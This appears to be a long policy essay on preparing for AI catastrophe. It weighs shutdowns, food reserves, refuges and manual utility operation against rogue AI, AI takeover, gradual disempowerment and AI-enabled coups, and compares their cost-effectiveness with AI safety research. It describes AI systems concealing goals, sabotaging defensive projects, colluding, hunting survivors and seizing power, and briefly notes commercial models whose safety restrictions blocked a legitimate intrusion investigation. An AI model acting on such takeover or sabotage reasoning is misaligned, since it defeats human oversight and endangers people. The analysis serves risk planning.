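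*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures that the United States might be able to take worldwide without help. The first is an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings might shield many computers, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war. The second measure, shutting down the internet, would be very difficult, probably incomplete and highly disruptive. The third, specialised AI that hunts the rogue system, is still speculative and might itself escape control.

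Vermeer concluded that acting alone at short notice would be risky and probably insufficient, and that preventing such a crisis was most important. He also warned that a drastic measure could damage people's ability to fight back more than it damaged the AI. Reserves would reduce that danger but would not make any of the three measures more likely to stop the system.

Governments have some basis for cooperating on a shutdown. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's AI Safety Governance Framework recognises loss of control as a danger and that China already has a unified emergency management system. But a joint shutdown would harm some countries much more than others. A country that imports most of its food would have a strong reason to refuse, so sharing reserves with such countries might help more than adding to a rich country's stocks.

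### Switching services back on

An escaped AI system could restart when the power returns, so Gruetzemacher wants people to remove it before they restore services. A hostile system might also have prepared to survive the shutdown and avoid discovery. Checking computers before reconnecting them could take weeks or months, and replacing them could take much longer.

Leaders would have to order a shutdown without knowing how long it would last. If a country had food and fuel for 90 days and the search took 180, its leaders would have to choose between restoring services too early and letting people run out of supplies. Restoring services in stages would help, because waterworks and hospitals could have power again while data centres stayed off, if engineers could power them separately. If the AI needed the network to operate, leaders could restore electricity and keep the network down, which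 would make the reserves last much longer.

### Reserves that depend on AI

A country might also need AI to distribute its reserves. If AI systems plan deliveries, schedule staff and control warehouses, a shutdown could leave food in storage with nobody able to organise its transport. People might also need AI to fight an escaped AI system. Hugging Face used AI to detect an intrusion by an AI agent and reconstruct what had happened. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety restrictions blocked the work, so it turned to another model, GLM, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). After a general shutdown, all of these models might be unavailable.

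*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, focuses on factors outside the AI system, including what people use it for and the environment they deploy it in. The same approach could protect reserves. A food agency could use AI to plan deliveries in normal times but keep printed routes, manual controls and staff who practise working without it. Some AI tools could run on isolated computers, though leaders would need a way to confirm that the escaped system had not reached those computers.

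Without such precautions, a shutdown will become more harmful as AI takes over more essential work. In the earlier example, if growing dependence doubled the deaths from a shutdown from 100 million to 200 million, the threshold for acting would rise from 10% to 20%. Reserves that halved the harm would only return the threshold to 10%, so a government would have to keep improving them as dependence grew just to hold it there.

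## Takeover by an AI that plans against the defences

If an emergency shutdown failed or came too late, people would face a hostile AI system that was still running. Unlike a volcanic eruption, such a system could look for survivors and find out where the refuges are and what they cannot withstand. Many people who expect an AI takeover therefore think refuges, food stores and radios would be useless against one. Beckstead called runaway AI an overkill scenario for this reason.

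In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence, an AI system that surpasses people at nearly every mental task, would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like today's methods. They think people can predict this outcome without knowing the AI's plan, just as a beginner can expect to lose to the best chess program without knowing which moves it will make.

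In September 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic also warned publicly that rogue superintelligent systems could destroy humanity, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

People who share this view see little point in preparing for a takeover. In *When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?*, Norman (2026) wrote that even the most luxurious bunker would not help against an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people want), and he recommends preparing for less extreme disasters. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) objected that a survey about resilience seemed to assume that humans would still exist. According to *Summary: High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad thinks that settling other planets is unlikely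 to protect humanity from misaligned AI.

The chess comparison is incomplete because chess players start with the same pieces. A strong amateur can beat a world champion who starts without a queen and both rooks. Humanity starts with the factories, power stations and armies, so the outcome depends on whether the AI system is skilled enough to overcome that disadvantage. Resilience measures could increase the disadvantage, but this would change the outcome only if the contest were fairly close.

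### A hazard that can choose

Suppose a catastrophe could kill the last survivors by three routes, which succeed with chances of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. New defences cut the first to 0.1. A blind hazard, equally likely to take any of the routes, used to succeed half the time and now succeeds a third of the time:

(0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4) ÷ 3 = 0.50

(0.1 + 0.5 + 0.4) ÷ 3 = 0.33

An adversary that knows these chances always picks the route most likely to succeed. Before the defences, that was the first route, with a 0.6 chance of success. Now it is the second, with a 0.5 chance. The defences reduce the adversary's chance of success by only a sixth, compared with a third for the blind hazard. The table shows what happens if people go on to defend the other routes equally well.

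| Routes cut to 0.1 | Blind hazard | Adversary that picks the best route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| First | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| First and second | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| All three | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Against the adversary, the last defence lowers the risk by 0.3, more than the other two combined. A country that can afford only one or two defences gets much less protection for its money. It gets none if it defends only the second route, because the adversary was going to use the first. Planners also can't be sure that they have found every route. If an overlooked fourth route had a 0.4 chance of success, the adversary would still succeed 40% of the time even with the other three defended.

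The layers of defence that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe work better than this because a danger has to get through all of them, whereas an attacker with several routes needs only one to work.

The calculation assumes that the adversary knows about the defences. If it still believed that the first route had a 60% chance of success, it would take that route and succeed only 10% of the time. Secrecy could therefore be more useful than another defence. However, a defence can help make a threat of shutdown credible enough to deter an AI system only if the system knows about it. A large public programme would also be hard to hide from a system that could read a government's purchase records.

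### Trying again, waiting and using the defences

So far the adversary gets only one attempt. If it could try all three routes, and each succeeded or failed independently of the others, its chance of at least one success before the defences would be

1 − (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.88

Cutting the first route to 0.1 would lower this to 0.73. The defences would help, but the adversary would still probably win.

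Survivors may also be unable to outlast an AI system that keeps searching for them, whereas survivors of a nuclear war with enough food can wait for the soot to clear. Suppose 800 hidden groups survive a takeover, and each has a 10% chance of discovery every year. After 50 years, about four groups would be left on average, and after 64 years fewer than one. Starting with 1,600 groups would delay that point by less than seven years. Halving the yearly chance of discovery instead would roughly double the time, to about 130 years. Hiding refuges well would therefore help much more than building extra ones, though better sensors could make the hiding useless.

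The defences could help an attacker. A register of shelters would show where to find the people best able to resist. An attacker could make computer-controlled air filters fail, or use a compromised health agency to distribute harmful vaccines. Simple equipment such as a hand pump or a rubber respirator would be harder to use against its owner.

### How hard would it be to kill everyone?

A RAND team tried to answer this in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Vermeer, who led the team, explained its method in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and they started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then looked for a scenario that would disprove it. They asked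 only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count catastrophes that left survivors.

The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI system launched all of the world's warheads, which number more than 12,000, some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. There are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

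Pathogens were a more plausible threat. One that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team concluded that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected. An AI system would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not determine whether pathogens were likely to cause extinction, but did not rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

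The third route was deliberately heating the planet. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, perhaps near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat but was unsure how AI would contribute to it.

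The team concluded that for any of these routes, an AI system would need to aim for extinction, control the relevant physical systems, persuade or deceive people well enough to avoid detection, and keep working without human maintenance. Vermeer thinks developers could plausibly create such a system, perhaps by accident.

The findings on pathogens are encouraging for refuges, because isolated communities were the main obstacle to extinction. A refuge that kept out a disease would force the attacker to find its occupants and kill them in some other way. A refuge would protect much less against the gases, since its occupants would have to stay inside for centuries. To improve humanity's chances of survival, Vermeer advised reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance, but he did not mention refuges or food stores.

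The team also recognised that an attacker might combine methods. As The Sociable reported, a pathogen might not need to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear weapons then hit the remaining population centres. A small surviving population would also be more vulnerable to natural disasters and could die out later.

### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) argues that an AI system would not need to kill everyone at once, because it could take control with far fewer deaths and then cause extinction by any means and at any speed. The essay's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population of nine million, and led the Netherlands to surrender.

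The example shows that a small number of deaths can make a country surrender. But German troops were already in the Netherlands, and the occupation ended after five years because other countries kept fighting, so the example gives little reason to think that control would be permanent. Still, if the Observatory is right, refuges would not help at the decisive moment. People who surrendered would have no reason to go into one, and an AI system in control could look for anyone who did.

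The Observatory also criticised RAND for examining only three routes, since a superintelligence might find others. A reader replied that even a superintelligence would have a limited set of tools, so critics should describe another strategy that could work. Neither side can settle this with evidence, because RAND could test only the routes people had thought of, and nobody can estimate how likely an unknown route is to succeed.

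### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has made a more hopeful case in response to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its bad ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds superhuman AI that conceals its goals and gains the government's trust. A successor called Consensus-1 ends up controlling the world. It kills most people with biological weapons, and drones hunt down survivors in places such as bunkers and submarines.

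*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reposts Buterin's essay on the forum LessWrong, with comments from Kokotajlo and other researchers. Buterin largely accepted the AI 2027 scenario's technological forecasts for the sake of argument, but doubted that the final killing would be so easy. He argued that air filters, disinfecting lamps and pathogen sensors could stop much of a biological attack. With technology as advanced as the scenario assumes, people might even wear a device that made and injected treatments as soon as an infection appeared.

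Buterin also thought the scenario was inconsistent about who would benefit from progress. In it, AI cures ageing by 2029 and nanobots are listed among the emerging technologies of 2030, yet everyone else's defences barely improve. He argued that if the world's strongest AI could turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second strongest could install filters and sensors in buildings. He claimed only that a bioweapon would be unlikely to kill everyone neatly; he still thought a biological war with AI would be extremely dangerous and did not expect a clean human victory.

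For this, local authorities that did not all answer to Consensus-1 would have to handle physical security, including defence against drones and pathogens. People would also need good tools for detecting manipulation. Buterin preferred protecting everyone to having a central power hunt down threats, because a powerful AI system could take over a central defence and use it to attack.

Kokotajlo accepted that a real takeover might be messier than his scenario, more like a war than a single strike. He agreed that defences could prevent an immediate total victory for the AI, but did not accept that they would stop it from winning. For example, even if France had a power grid that a superintelligence could not hack, it would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built in both American and Chinese factories.

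### Who would build the defences?

The researcher Abram Demski objected in the discussion that AI systems would be designing the technology in Buterin's essay by the time it existed, and that in the scenario all the best ones are on the same side. They could fail to develop a filter or vaccine that threatened their plans, or produce a poor version. Another commenter suggested that they might sell filters that stopped every virus except the one they intended to release.

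Buterin's argument therefore depends on a rival AI system that is both trustworthy and nearly as capable. Kokotajlo thinks such a rival is unlikely, because leading companies might merge or drive their competitors out of business. He also thinks that a rival six months behind would probably lose, and that making an AI system trustworthy might take more than three months. Tom Davidson, another researcher, thought a six-month gap might not matter much, because installing physical equipment across a country takes years.

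Davidson also proposed a way to detect sabotage. A company could ask its AI system for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts found an excellent idea that the system had missed, the company could treat this as some evidence of deliberate sabotage and train the system to stop. Kokotajlo replied that people would disagree about which projects were best, so a system could support many good ones and quietly neglect those that threatened it. He conceded that things would be different if everyone at the company distrusted the system and wanted the defences. Davidson's test works best for ideas that people already understand, because they might never notice that a system was withholding an invention no human had thought of.

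Several untrustworthy AI systems might also cooperate against humanity. Lukas Finnveden thought they could probably communicate and might agree to divide up the world's resources. Davidson answered that one of them might instead make a deal with people and expose the others, partly because courts and contracts can make human promises credible. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated, but they all came from one company, so the attack is weaker evidence about systems from rival developers.

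Yudkowsky asked why, if defensive AI was supposed to stay ahead, no AI tool had existed in advance to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots sometimes encourage. His question is a fair challenge to anyone who assumes that defences will appear automatically. But filters, respirators and food stores do not require advanced AI. If people make and test them before relying on AI for the work, Demski's objection is much weaker, although a superintelligence might still find a way past them.

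### An early attempt by a weaker AI

An AI system that expected to become stronger would have a reason to delay a takeover. But one that expected developers to replace it soon might attempt a takeover despite a poor chance of success. A system might also misjudge its chances, or attack for a goal short of ruling the world.

A weaker system would probably have to use existing means. It might attack power grids and banks, blackmail officials, or pay people to release a known pathogen. It would aim to cause enough confusion to gather money, computers and human helpers before anyone could stop it. Respirators, emergency power and trusted radio messages would help much as they would in a terrorist attack. They could keep essential services running while people looked for the system and cut off its access to computers.

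Such a system would also depend on people. Its computers need electricity and spare parts, and the industries that supply them need miners, engineers and lorry drivers. The Sociable reported that in RAND's pathogen scenario, the infrastructure AI depends on today would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. An AI system that attacked before it had robots to do this work might therefore destroy itself by killing too many people, so it would have a strong reason to keep many alive.

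Workers would have some power over an AI that still depended on them. They could refuse to run its power stations, but only if the AI could not easily starve them into obedience. Local food and water supplies under human control would make a strike easier to sustain. The workers' power would shrink as robots improved, and the AI might be able to get enough cooperation by paying or tricking people. The Existential Risk Observatory thinks that capable robots may not be far away, and that an AI could hire people in the meantime.

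Surviving one takeover attempt would give people time to prevent the next, but these measures would not ensure that they used it well. Yudkowsky noted that, after Covid-19, governments did not stop laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous. If companies released an even stronger system a year after a failed takeover, the food stores would have given humanity only one more year.

### Survivors of an indifferent AI

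An AI system that took over might leave people alive because it had no reason to kill them. *How to survive in an AGI cataclysm* distinguishes a system whose goal is to kill people from one that seeks only the materials they are made of or live on. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) The essay suggests getting as far away as possible, perhaps on a boat, since the ocean might be a low-priority source of raw materials. It also argues that once a system had spread widely and prevented anyone from building a rival, people would no longer be a threat to it.

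A commenter replied that being harmless would not be enough, because humans kill plenty of harmless ants. People would need to be useful to the system, or killing them would have to take more resources than they used up. They might also die from side effects, such as pollution from millions of rocket launches.

If the system took over cities, power stations and ports but ignored some rural areas, people in those areas would live much as they would after a lasting loss of industry. Hand tools, seeds and instructions for farming without fuel could keep many of them alive. Resilience measures would help these survivors more than any others, though nobody knows how likely this outcome is.

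A refuge is also supposed to help civilisation recover, which would be much harder. A small farming community uses few resources and threatens nobody. A community that built factories and computers would be easier to detect and might look like a rival, so the AI might tolerate survivors only while they did not rebuild. One commenter discussing Buterin's essay expected that people could perhaps stay hidden in a bunker for decades but would be detected as soon as they tried to do anything.

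### What would count as a success?

The earlier calculation across AI pathways assumed that resilience measures remove 1% of the existential risk from takeover. To see what that would require, suppose the measures reduce the risk only from early attempts by weaker AI systems and do nothing against a system that far outmatches humanity. The table shows how much of the total takeover risk they would then remove.

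| Share of takeover risk from early attempts (all numbers invented) | If people run the defences and remove 20% of that risk | If AI can tamper with them and they remove 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 6% | 1.5% |

The results range from 0.25% to 6%. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably choose a figure lower than those in the first row, because they expect a superintelligence to win easily. Someone who expects AI to improve slowly, with several failed attempts, might choose the last row. Governments can more easily influence the difference between the two columns, because they can decide now whether people will be able to operate water systems, food stores and radios without the AI systems that might attack them.

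The table counts only existential risk, which includes a permanent loss of human influence. If a billion people survived on emergency food but an AI system ruled them forever, the measures would have removed none of that risk. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives one reason to consider this a serious loss even if people lived well: without a considerable share of the world's resources, they could never develop as far as the AI systems in charge. A government trying to save lives could still count a billion survivors as a great success.

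## Gradual loss of human influence and seizure of power by a few

People could also lose control of the future while food, power and communications keep working. Companies and governments might hand one decision after another to AI, or a small group might use obedient AI systems to take over a state. Grain stores and spare generators would therefore offer little direct protection. Such measures matter here mainly because they can increase or reduce people's dependence on whoever runs essential services.

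### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to function. In the United States, labour's share of GDP has been about 60% for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies therefore have to employ people and sell them things they want.

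Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even dictatorships need people to staff the secret police. If a government harms the families its soldiers come from, the soldiers may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. The need for skilled workers and a motivated army has also given governments a reason to fund schools and extend political rights.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to reduce the need for human workers and decision-makers. A firm that wants human approval for every decision may fall behind a rival whose AI decides faster, and governments fear falling behind other countries. As AI does more of the work, strikes become less effective, and the state collects more of its tax from AI profits and less from workers. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money lobbying against limits on it.

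The closest existing examples are rentier states, which live mostly on income such as oil revenue. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI, warns that governments living on AI revenue would lose their incentive to look after citizens. It overstates the comparison by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Many citizens there live fairly well but have little say in government, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, so established institutions may survive a change in the source of government revenue. But Norway still needs its people as workers, officials and soldiers, and AI could reduce that need too.

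*How to Count AIs* (2026) takes the more hopeful view that the remedies are political, because people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections could continue but matter less as politicians rely on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) gives a small example of officials losing sight of what a machine does in their name. An automated system demanded debts from welfare recipients and left them to prove its figures wrong. Ministers were insulated from the harm until its scale forced a Royal Commission. Human institutions eventually exposed the failure, which gives the hopeful view some support.

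### Losing influence in good times

Most people might experience the early stages as prosperity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a scenario in which automated farms produce more food at lower prices, houses get cheaper and several governments redistribute the profits. People do not revolt, because life improves at first and resistance seems pointless. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before AI can do all of them. A government that waited for a shortage before opening its reserves might not see one until people had already lost much of their influence.

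Food shortages could come later if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy. Emergency food would help for a while, but the shortage would not end on its own, as a nuclear winter does when sunlight returns. Resilient food factories would also have to pay the higher prices for land and energy.

The measures would help more if the decline ended in a sudden breakdown. Kulveit and colleagues describe a hypothesis by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Food and backup power might make that collapse recoverable. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted. If a war or a long blackout interrupted it, institutions would need people again, at least for a while.

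### Coups that need fewer people

In 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law, and some military commanders refused orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that their refusal probably prevented a greater catastrophe, and that AI systems loyal to a leader would remove this check. A large bureaucracy also slows leaders down, because their orders pass through many officials who can delay them.

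Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, and each has a 90% chance of obeying, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 obey is 12% (0.9²⁰). If AI systems that always obey replace 15 of them, the chance that everyone obeys rises to 59% (0.9⁵). Real commanders watch what their colleagues do, so their refusals would cluster. Copies of one AI model might behave even more alike. If the developers had trained the model to refuse unlawful orders, and the training worked, the copies could block the coup in every unit at once.

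*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers how foreign enemies, people already in government, and employees of the companies that build automated forces might use those forces to seize power. A cyberattack would be especially attractive to a foreign enemy, because it could disable the other side and also give the attacker control of its weapons.

A group could also seize power less directly, by threatening essential services. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a forum post, argues that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model makes some coups more plausible by reducing the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption. The countries most at risk might be those with weak governments, digital infrastructure concentrated in a few places and poor civilian control of the army, though the post offers this list as intuition. Causing disruption is much easier than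 governing afterwards, because a group that shuts down the banks still needs people or machines to carry out its orders.

### Self-sufficiency as bargaining power

Resilience measures could make it harder to blackmail a city by hacking its infrastructure. If the city can run its water and power by hand, the hackers have less to threaten it with. People who can feed themselves, run services without AI and communicate outside AI-run channels are harder to coerce. A hospital that can treat patients without its AI system is also able to cancel the contract for that system.

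How much this helps depends on what the other side would lose. Economists often model a negotiation by assuming that each side gets what it could have had without a deal, and that they split the rest equally. Suppose rulers and people together produce 100. Let r be what the rulers could produce alone and h what the people could produce alone. Then

people's share = h + (100 − r − h) ÷ 2 = (100 + h − r) ÷ 2

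| All numbers invented | Rulers alone (r) | People alone (h) | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side needs the other | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| AI replaces most workers | 80 | 0 | 10 |
| The same, with lasting self-sufficiency | 80 | 10 | 15 |
| The same, with 90 days of supplies | 80 | 0.25 | 10.1 |

In the last row, 90 days of self-sufficiency is worth almost nothing because it is spread over a ten-year dispute. Lasting self-sufficiency raises the people's share by half, but this recovers only 5 of the 40 points they lost when the rulers stopped needing them. Even this gain assumes that the rulers cannot seize the farms and wells.

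### What a water utility would need

In March 2026 a ransomware attack disabled the control system at the waterworks in Minot, North Dakota, which serves about 80,000 people. Operators read gauges by hand for 16 hours, and it took more than two weeks to get a new server running, according to National Law Review's *Water Treatment Facility Downed with Ransomware Attack*. The attack did not affect the water supply.

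Hackers targeted more than 30 water systems in Minnesota over two days in July. Staff kept most of the affected utilities running by hand, but Braham's well and treatment plant stopped until operators restored them, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*. National Law Review's *Cyber-Attack Downs More Than 30 Water Utilities Simultaneously* (2026) reports that some towns asked residents to use less water because they had little stored. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* reports that utilities in at least seven states had incidents, with effects that included flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater into the pipes.

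These cases show that many utilities can manage without their computers for a short time. Refusing an AI system or a hostile government could mean doing so for years. A rough calculation for a city of 80,000 gives an idea of what that would require.

- **Staff.** Keeping one post filled around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four full-time workers. If manual operation needed five such posts, the utility would need 21 trained people.
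- **Disinfectant.** At 400 litres per person per day and 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre, the city would use 64 kilograms of chlorine a day, or about 23 tonnes a year. Liquid bleach weakens in storage, but a utility with the right equipment could make its own from roughly 75 tonnes of salt a year.
- **Electricity.** At half a kilowatt-hour per cubic metre, pumping and treatment would take 16,000 kilowatt-hours a day. That is the average output of about four megawatts of solar panels, which would also need batteries and extra capacity for the winter.

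The utility would also need spare parts, and its staff would need food and pay. Rationing water to 50 litres per person would cut the chlorine needed for a year to about 3 tonnes, ignoring leaks. But extra salt would not stop a government from freezing the utility's bank account or arresting its managers.

Official plans provide part of this. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *CI Fortify* (2025) encourages operators to prepare to isolate vital control systems from other networks for three months while maintaining services, and to be able to rebuild those systems quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* reports that the American cybersecurity agency CISA wants operators to plan for weeks or months of isolation and to rehearse manual operation. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* advises water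 utilities to record every outside connection, remove dependencies that would break isolation, test the plan and keep a paper copy. These plans cover computer networks, and operators would still need lorries to bring chemicals and parts.

If a city stopped trusting the AI that ran its waterworks, it could switch the system off and operate by hand while it installed another. Three months of manual operation would probably be enough time to replace the supplier. This helps protect against gradual disempowerment because the city could still take the work back. Water utilities may also find it easier than most companies to keep manual skills, since they usually have no local competitor to undercut them. But one independent waterworks would not give its city much influence over a national government. For that, people would need to keep similar control over food, electricity and payments in many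 places at once for years, which emergency stocks lasting a few weeks could not sustain.

### When reserves strengthen those in power

Central reserves could also make people easier to control. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state that distributes AI-produced wealth gains economic leverage over its citizens. A national food reserve could have the same effect in a crisis, since a ruler could send food to loyal districts first. A digital rationing system would also record where people were, and a ruler could use it to cut off an opponent's family.

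A refuge for leaders reduces their dependence on everyone else. With their own food, electricity and guards, they could wait out a general strike or the disorder that followed a coup. Continuity-of-government plans might also help usurpers look legitimate if they controlled the official bunker and the line of succession.

Emergency powers are probably the greater danger, because they let a leader act before anyone has checked the reasons. South Korea's president used martial law, which is meant for real emergencies. A future leader could invent an AI emergency and shut down the networks the opposition uses while keeping the government's own running. A usurper with the secret keys that authenticate emergency broadcasts could also make false orders look official. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that governments can already weaken voters' control by restricting what citizens may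 do, and that unequal access to AI could make this worse.

The design of the reserves can reduce these dangers. The same amount of grain gives a ruler less power if 500 towns hold it than if one ministry does, especially if the law fixes the rations in advance. Local stores cost more to run, though, and a town with plenty might refuse to share. Legislatures could require a second body to confirm an emergency shutdown within days, and that body would need communications that the leader could not switch off.

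Other measures address these pathways more directly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI systems may own and taxing AI revenue. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that adopt them alone could fall behind. Forethought recommends logging how officials use AI, limiting how much autonomous force one person can command and requiring several people to authorise its use. It also supports secure communications and tools for checking where information came from. These could help citizens organise against a slow concentration of power but would not stop a sudden takeover with advanced weapons.

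## Costs, priorities and side effects

Money spent on grain stores, radios or refuges cannot be spent on research that might prevent an AI catastrophe. Two papers by the same team compare these uses, and both favour preparing for disaster, at least for the first dollars spent. But most of the team's numbers are guesses, and some are now out of date.

### Resilient foods or AI safety research?

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, estimated what share of humanity's long-term potential each dollar would save. For research and planning on resilient foods, the calculation is roughly

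share saved = yearly chance of a catastrophe × years the plans stay useful × share of potential lost in the catastrophe × part of that loss the plans prevent

The model has two versions. One combines Denkenberger's inputs with a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes, and the other uses Sandberg's inputs. The table shows the averages.

| Average input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
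|---|---|---|
| Cost of research and planning | $80 million | $40 million |
| Years the plans stay useful | 20 | 75 |
| Yearly chance of a full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Long-term potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Part of that loss the plans prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of losing about a tenth of the world's food production | 3% | 0.9% |
| Long-term potential lost in such a shortfall | 13% | 0.03% |

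For nuclear war alone, the survey inputs imply that spending $80 million would save about 1.5% of humanity's potential (0.6% × 20 × 42% × 30%). Sandberg's inputs imply about 0.5% for $40 million. The results differ far more for smaller food shortfalls. Preparing for these is worth about as much as preparing for nuclear war under the survey inputs, but about a hundredth as much under Sandberg's.

The AI side starts from a chance of roughly 5% that AI destroys humanity's potential. It assumes that about 500 people will be working on safety when dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling their work would prevent another 3% of the bad outcomes. An extra researcher costs $6 million over a career and, by drawing in others, adds 2.3 people to the field on average. The first newcomers also achieve about 1.4 times as much as the average one. So

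share of AI risk prevented = 3% ÷ 500 × 1.4 × 2.3 ≈ 0.02%

If the risk is 5%, each researcher saves about 0.001% of humanity's potential. Eighty million dollars would pay for 13 of them, who together would save about 0.013%, compared with 1.5% for the food plans.

This shortcut favors resilient foods. In the full model, Denkenberger and colleagues gave each input a range of values and sampled 32,000 combinations. For each version of the model, the next table shows the estimated ratio of resilient foods' cost-effectiveness to that of AI safety research, and the estimated probability that resilient foods are more cost-effective.

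| Money spent on resilient foods | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar in 2022 | 400 times (98% confident) | 100 times (99%) |
| The average dollar of the whole programme | 20 times (92%) | 10 times (97%) |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 times (84%) | 4 times (93%) |

These percentages apply only if the model is broadly right. Denkenberger and colleagues warned that uncertainty about the far future and about the model itself "significantly reduces our overall confidence". To reverse the result for the next dollar, they had to set three survey inputs, or five of Sandberg's, to pessimistic values at the same time. But they changed only the inputs for food, so this test does not show what would happen if AI safety research were more valuable than they assumed.

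Denkenberger and Tieman, another of the paper's four authors, also had a stake in the answer because they worked at ALLFED, the charity that would probably receive much of the money. The survey went to 32 researchers and eight replied. Four of those eight were affiliated with ALLFED, and two were authors of the paper. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledged that this could make resilient foods look better than they are. But two of the four authors had also published on AI safety, and Sandberg's version does not rely on the survey.

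### Preparing for a loss of industry

In the 2021 companion paper, Denkenberger and colleagues applied the same method to the loss of electricity and industry. The money would pay for a shortwave radio network, tested instructions for living without industry, and government plans. Sandberg again supplied one set of inputs. The other set relied partly on a poll of people who had heard a presentation on the subject at a 2018 conference on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good.

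On average, the audience's answers implied that spending $30 million on preparations would prevent 40% of the long-term loss from a global collapse of industry, while Sandberg put the figure at 3%. With the other inputs at their averages, the preparations would save about 0.5% of humanity's potential in the audience's version and 0.004% in Sandberg's. As a result, the confidence that the 30 millionth dollar would do more good than AI safety research was 88% in the audience's version and 50% in Sandberg's.

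In both versions, the probability was about 99% that the next dollar spent on such preparations would do more good than one spent on AI safety research. This is partly because less than $100,000 had gone directly into them, and in the model the first dollars do the most good. That assumption seems reasonable for collecting instructions and getting them to people with radios, which would cost very little.

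### Which numbers have aged

The food paper is old enough that Denkenberger and colleagues used GPT-3 as their example of AI becoming more general. Many people would now put the risk from AI well above 5%. Spending on AI safety has also grown from the paper's figure of about $10 million a year, and the eventual total of $3 billion it assumed now looks low. ALLFED has spent more on resilient foods since then, so the paper's figures for "the next dollar" no longer apply to additional spending today.

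The table shows how a tenfold change in one input affects the food paper's ratios. A ratio below one favours AI safety. The model assumes that an extra dollar does a tenth as much good once total spending on a cause is ten times larger.

| Change | 100 millionth dollar, survey version | 100 millionth dollar, Sandberg's | Next dollar in 2022, survey version | Next dollar in 2022, Sandberg's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
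| None | 6 | 4 | 400 | 100 |
| AI risk is ten times higher | 0.6 | 0.4 | 40 | 10 |
| AI safety spending is ten times higher | 60 | 40 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Both | 6 | 4 | 400 | 100 |
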